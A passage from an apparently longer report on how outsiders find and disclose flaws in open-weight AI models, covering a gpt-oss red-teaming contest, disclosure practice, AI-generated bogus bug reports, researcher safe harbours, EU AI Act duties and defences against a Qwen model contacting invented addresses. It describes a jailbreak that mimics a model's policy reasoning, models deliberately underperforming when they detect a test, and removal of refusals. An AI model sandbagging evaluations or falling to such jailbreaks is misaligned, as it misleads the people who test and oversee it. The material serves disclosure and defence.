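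Durner, one of the prizewinners, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the contest received more than 600 submissions and that fifteen teams presented their work at the closing symposium. At an hour per submission, one judge would need 15 working weeks to read them all once. The judges and organisers from the laboratories volunteered their time for this one contest, but a permanent reporting system probably couldn't rely on volunteers.

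The entry that Durner liked best bypassed the model's rules with text that imitated the model's deliberation about policy. The two researchers behind it then examined the activations and found that the model represented the planted text much like its own reasoning, which explained why the trick worked. The trick also worked on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, so testing the open model exposed a weakness in a product whose internals outsiders can't see. Durner's own entry covered refusals that gave way when the social framing of a request changed, leaks from documents supplied to the model, and deliberately poor performance when the model recognised a test.

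### Reporting a flaw

Contest organisers tell entrants where to send their findings, but a researcher working outside a contest has to work out who needs to know. The long-standing custom in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows a fixed time for a repair, and then publishes. With an open-weight model, the developer is only one of the parties who can act, so the site that hosts the files, the companies that sell access to the model, and everyone who has built a product on it may also need to know.

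*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three remedies. Researchers would use a standard form to report flaws. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, not just security holes, and protect the people who report them. A shared centre would pass each report to every developer and user it might concern, because a flaw in one model often exists in others. For example, the contest entry also worked on o4-mini.

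A good report includes the exact model and version, how to reproduce the behaviour, how often it appears, and who could be harmed. Cohere did fairly well by this standard. It identified the model, estimated the rate, and released a transcript with a script. Its disclosure lacked a comparison with other models and the result of the upload, and critics concentrated on those gaps. Publishing before the gaps were filled had a drawback, since headlines about Beijing probably reached far more people than the later measurements did. But those measurements might not exist if Cohere had reported privately to Alibaba and waited.

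Nobody is formally responsible for checking such a report. The groups that tested Cohere's claim did so voluntarily, and the claim was already famous.

### When false reports crowd out real ones

A reporting centre would also attract bad reports, which AI has made very easy to write. The best evidence comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Since 2019 the project had run a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting security flaws. It had confirmed 87 reports and paid out more than $100,000. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of that year's submissions were AI-written nonsense. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours.

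More than 15% of submissions used to identify real flaws, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. If three people each spend an hour on every report, finding one real flaw now takes about 60 hours of work, up from about 20. The maintainers first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, and banned those who submitted nonsense. At the end of January 2026 they stopped paying for reports to remove the incentive.

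Bug reports made with AI can be useful if someone competent checks them first. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find suspected faults in curl. He checked the results and sent the maintainers a long list, and they fixed about 50.

Reports on open-weight models can be easier to check than bug reports to curl, because they can include a full record of the run, which a computer can repeat before anyone reads the report. This would eliminate invented results with little human effort, but it would not catch honest misreadings of a repeatable effect, such as Kruger's "October 2025". A reporting centre would therefore still need people to judge whether each repeatable effect matters. Because real backdoors are rare, most alarms about them would be false.

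A centre could also ask people to include a control test on a comparable model with every submission. That would shift some of the work back to the person making the claim, but it would be hard for a volunteer with one graphics card.

### Protection for the people who look

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies for two safe harbours, or promises not to punish good-faith research. A legal one would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would stop companies from closing researchers' accounts. More than 350 people signed a letter in support.

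Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks, so they could probe AI systems for bias and other faults. The Office refused in October 2024, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' terms of service rather than from that law. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard promise to authorise good-faith testing of AI systems, which binds only the companies that adopt it.

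Nobody can revoke a researcher's access to a model they have downloaded and test on their own computer, so a technical safe harbour matters less to them. They still need protection when they use a hosted copy or have a closed model grade the outputs, as Agarwal's cancelled OpenAI key showed. A developer's promise also would not cover a hacking test that escaped and damaged somebody else's system.

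### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A free and open-source release is exempt from the documentation duties, but not from the copyright and training-data duties, if the parameters are public and the licence lets people use, modify and share the model. An open-weight licence with restrictions may not qualify, so whether a model is exempt depends on its licence's terms, such as those of the Qwen Community License, which Alibaba uses for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

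The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must test them adversarially, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office if they think its developer has broken the rules. They can use well-documented findings from outside researchers to support a complaint, but these duties do not require a developer to answer every researcher who reports a flaw.

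These rules mostly don't apply to people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they count as new developers only if the modification took more than about a third of the computing used to train the original, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The AI Act allows the Commission to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. With open weights, the developer can only delete the official files and ask hosting sites to remove their copies.

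KIberblick counted more than three million downloads of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in about two months, and Le Recul puts the number of models derived from the Qwen family at more than 113,000. If Alibaba released a corrected version, the people behind the derived models would each have to repeat their changes on top of it, and some would not want to. The more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face labelled "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed their refusals, exist because their makers rejected the developer's idea of safe behaviour.

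A hosting site can remove a file, attach a warning, or require people to identify themselves before downloading. Many users never visit the original model's page, so a warning there would be more useful if the site also copied it to the pages of derived models. A developer can publish a correction as a small add-on, and outsiders can make one too, as Soligo and colleagues did for Gemma. Users still have to install it.

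Users of Qwen3.8 could protect themselves without changing the weights. KIberblick advises them to block an agent's outgoing traffic except to approved addresses, block the address that provides cloud access keys, and log every command an agent attempts. People who only chat with the model, without giving it tools, face little risk because the model can't upload anything.

Lists of forbidden addresses worked less well because they cover only the forms that people have already seen. One attempt to remove the behaviour by editing neurons took three rounds because the model kept producing the address in other forms, once with "HTTP" in capitals. A broader rule avoids this problem. The programmer Rachid Chabane describes an agent program that contacts a remote host only if the host's name has already appeared in the user's text, a tool's output or the file that states the goal. The rule works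 without knowing why a model invents an address or which company owns it. But once someone has named a storage provider's domain, the model can contact any bucket it invents there.

### Whether the findings changed anything

The clearest effects were on users and researchers. People running Qwen3.8 agents built new safeguards, some of which would work for any model. The Gemma and Qwen3.6 discoveries gave Kane and colleagues natural test cases for their fine-tuning method.

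There is much less evidence that the discoveries affected developers. None of the four is known to have led a developer to correct or withdraw a released model. Alibaba may have changed its training privately, and anyone can easily test this on the next Qwen release by repeating Zenity's completions and seeing whether the address still appears. Moonshot did reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro after two government institutes had measured K3's, but the measurements may not have been the reason. Government institutes also have ways of getting a developer's attention that volunteers lack.

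Outside findings seem to matter most when someone other than the developer can act on them. The Qwen3.8 reports included a precaution that any competent administrator could take the same day. A hospital or company can do nothing comparable in response to a report that GLM-5.3 thinks about its own training. The value of that report depends almost entirely on whether Z.AI, or another laboratory training a similar model, investigates it.
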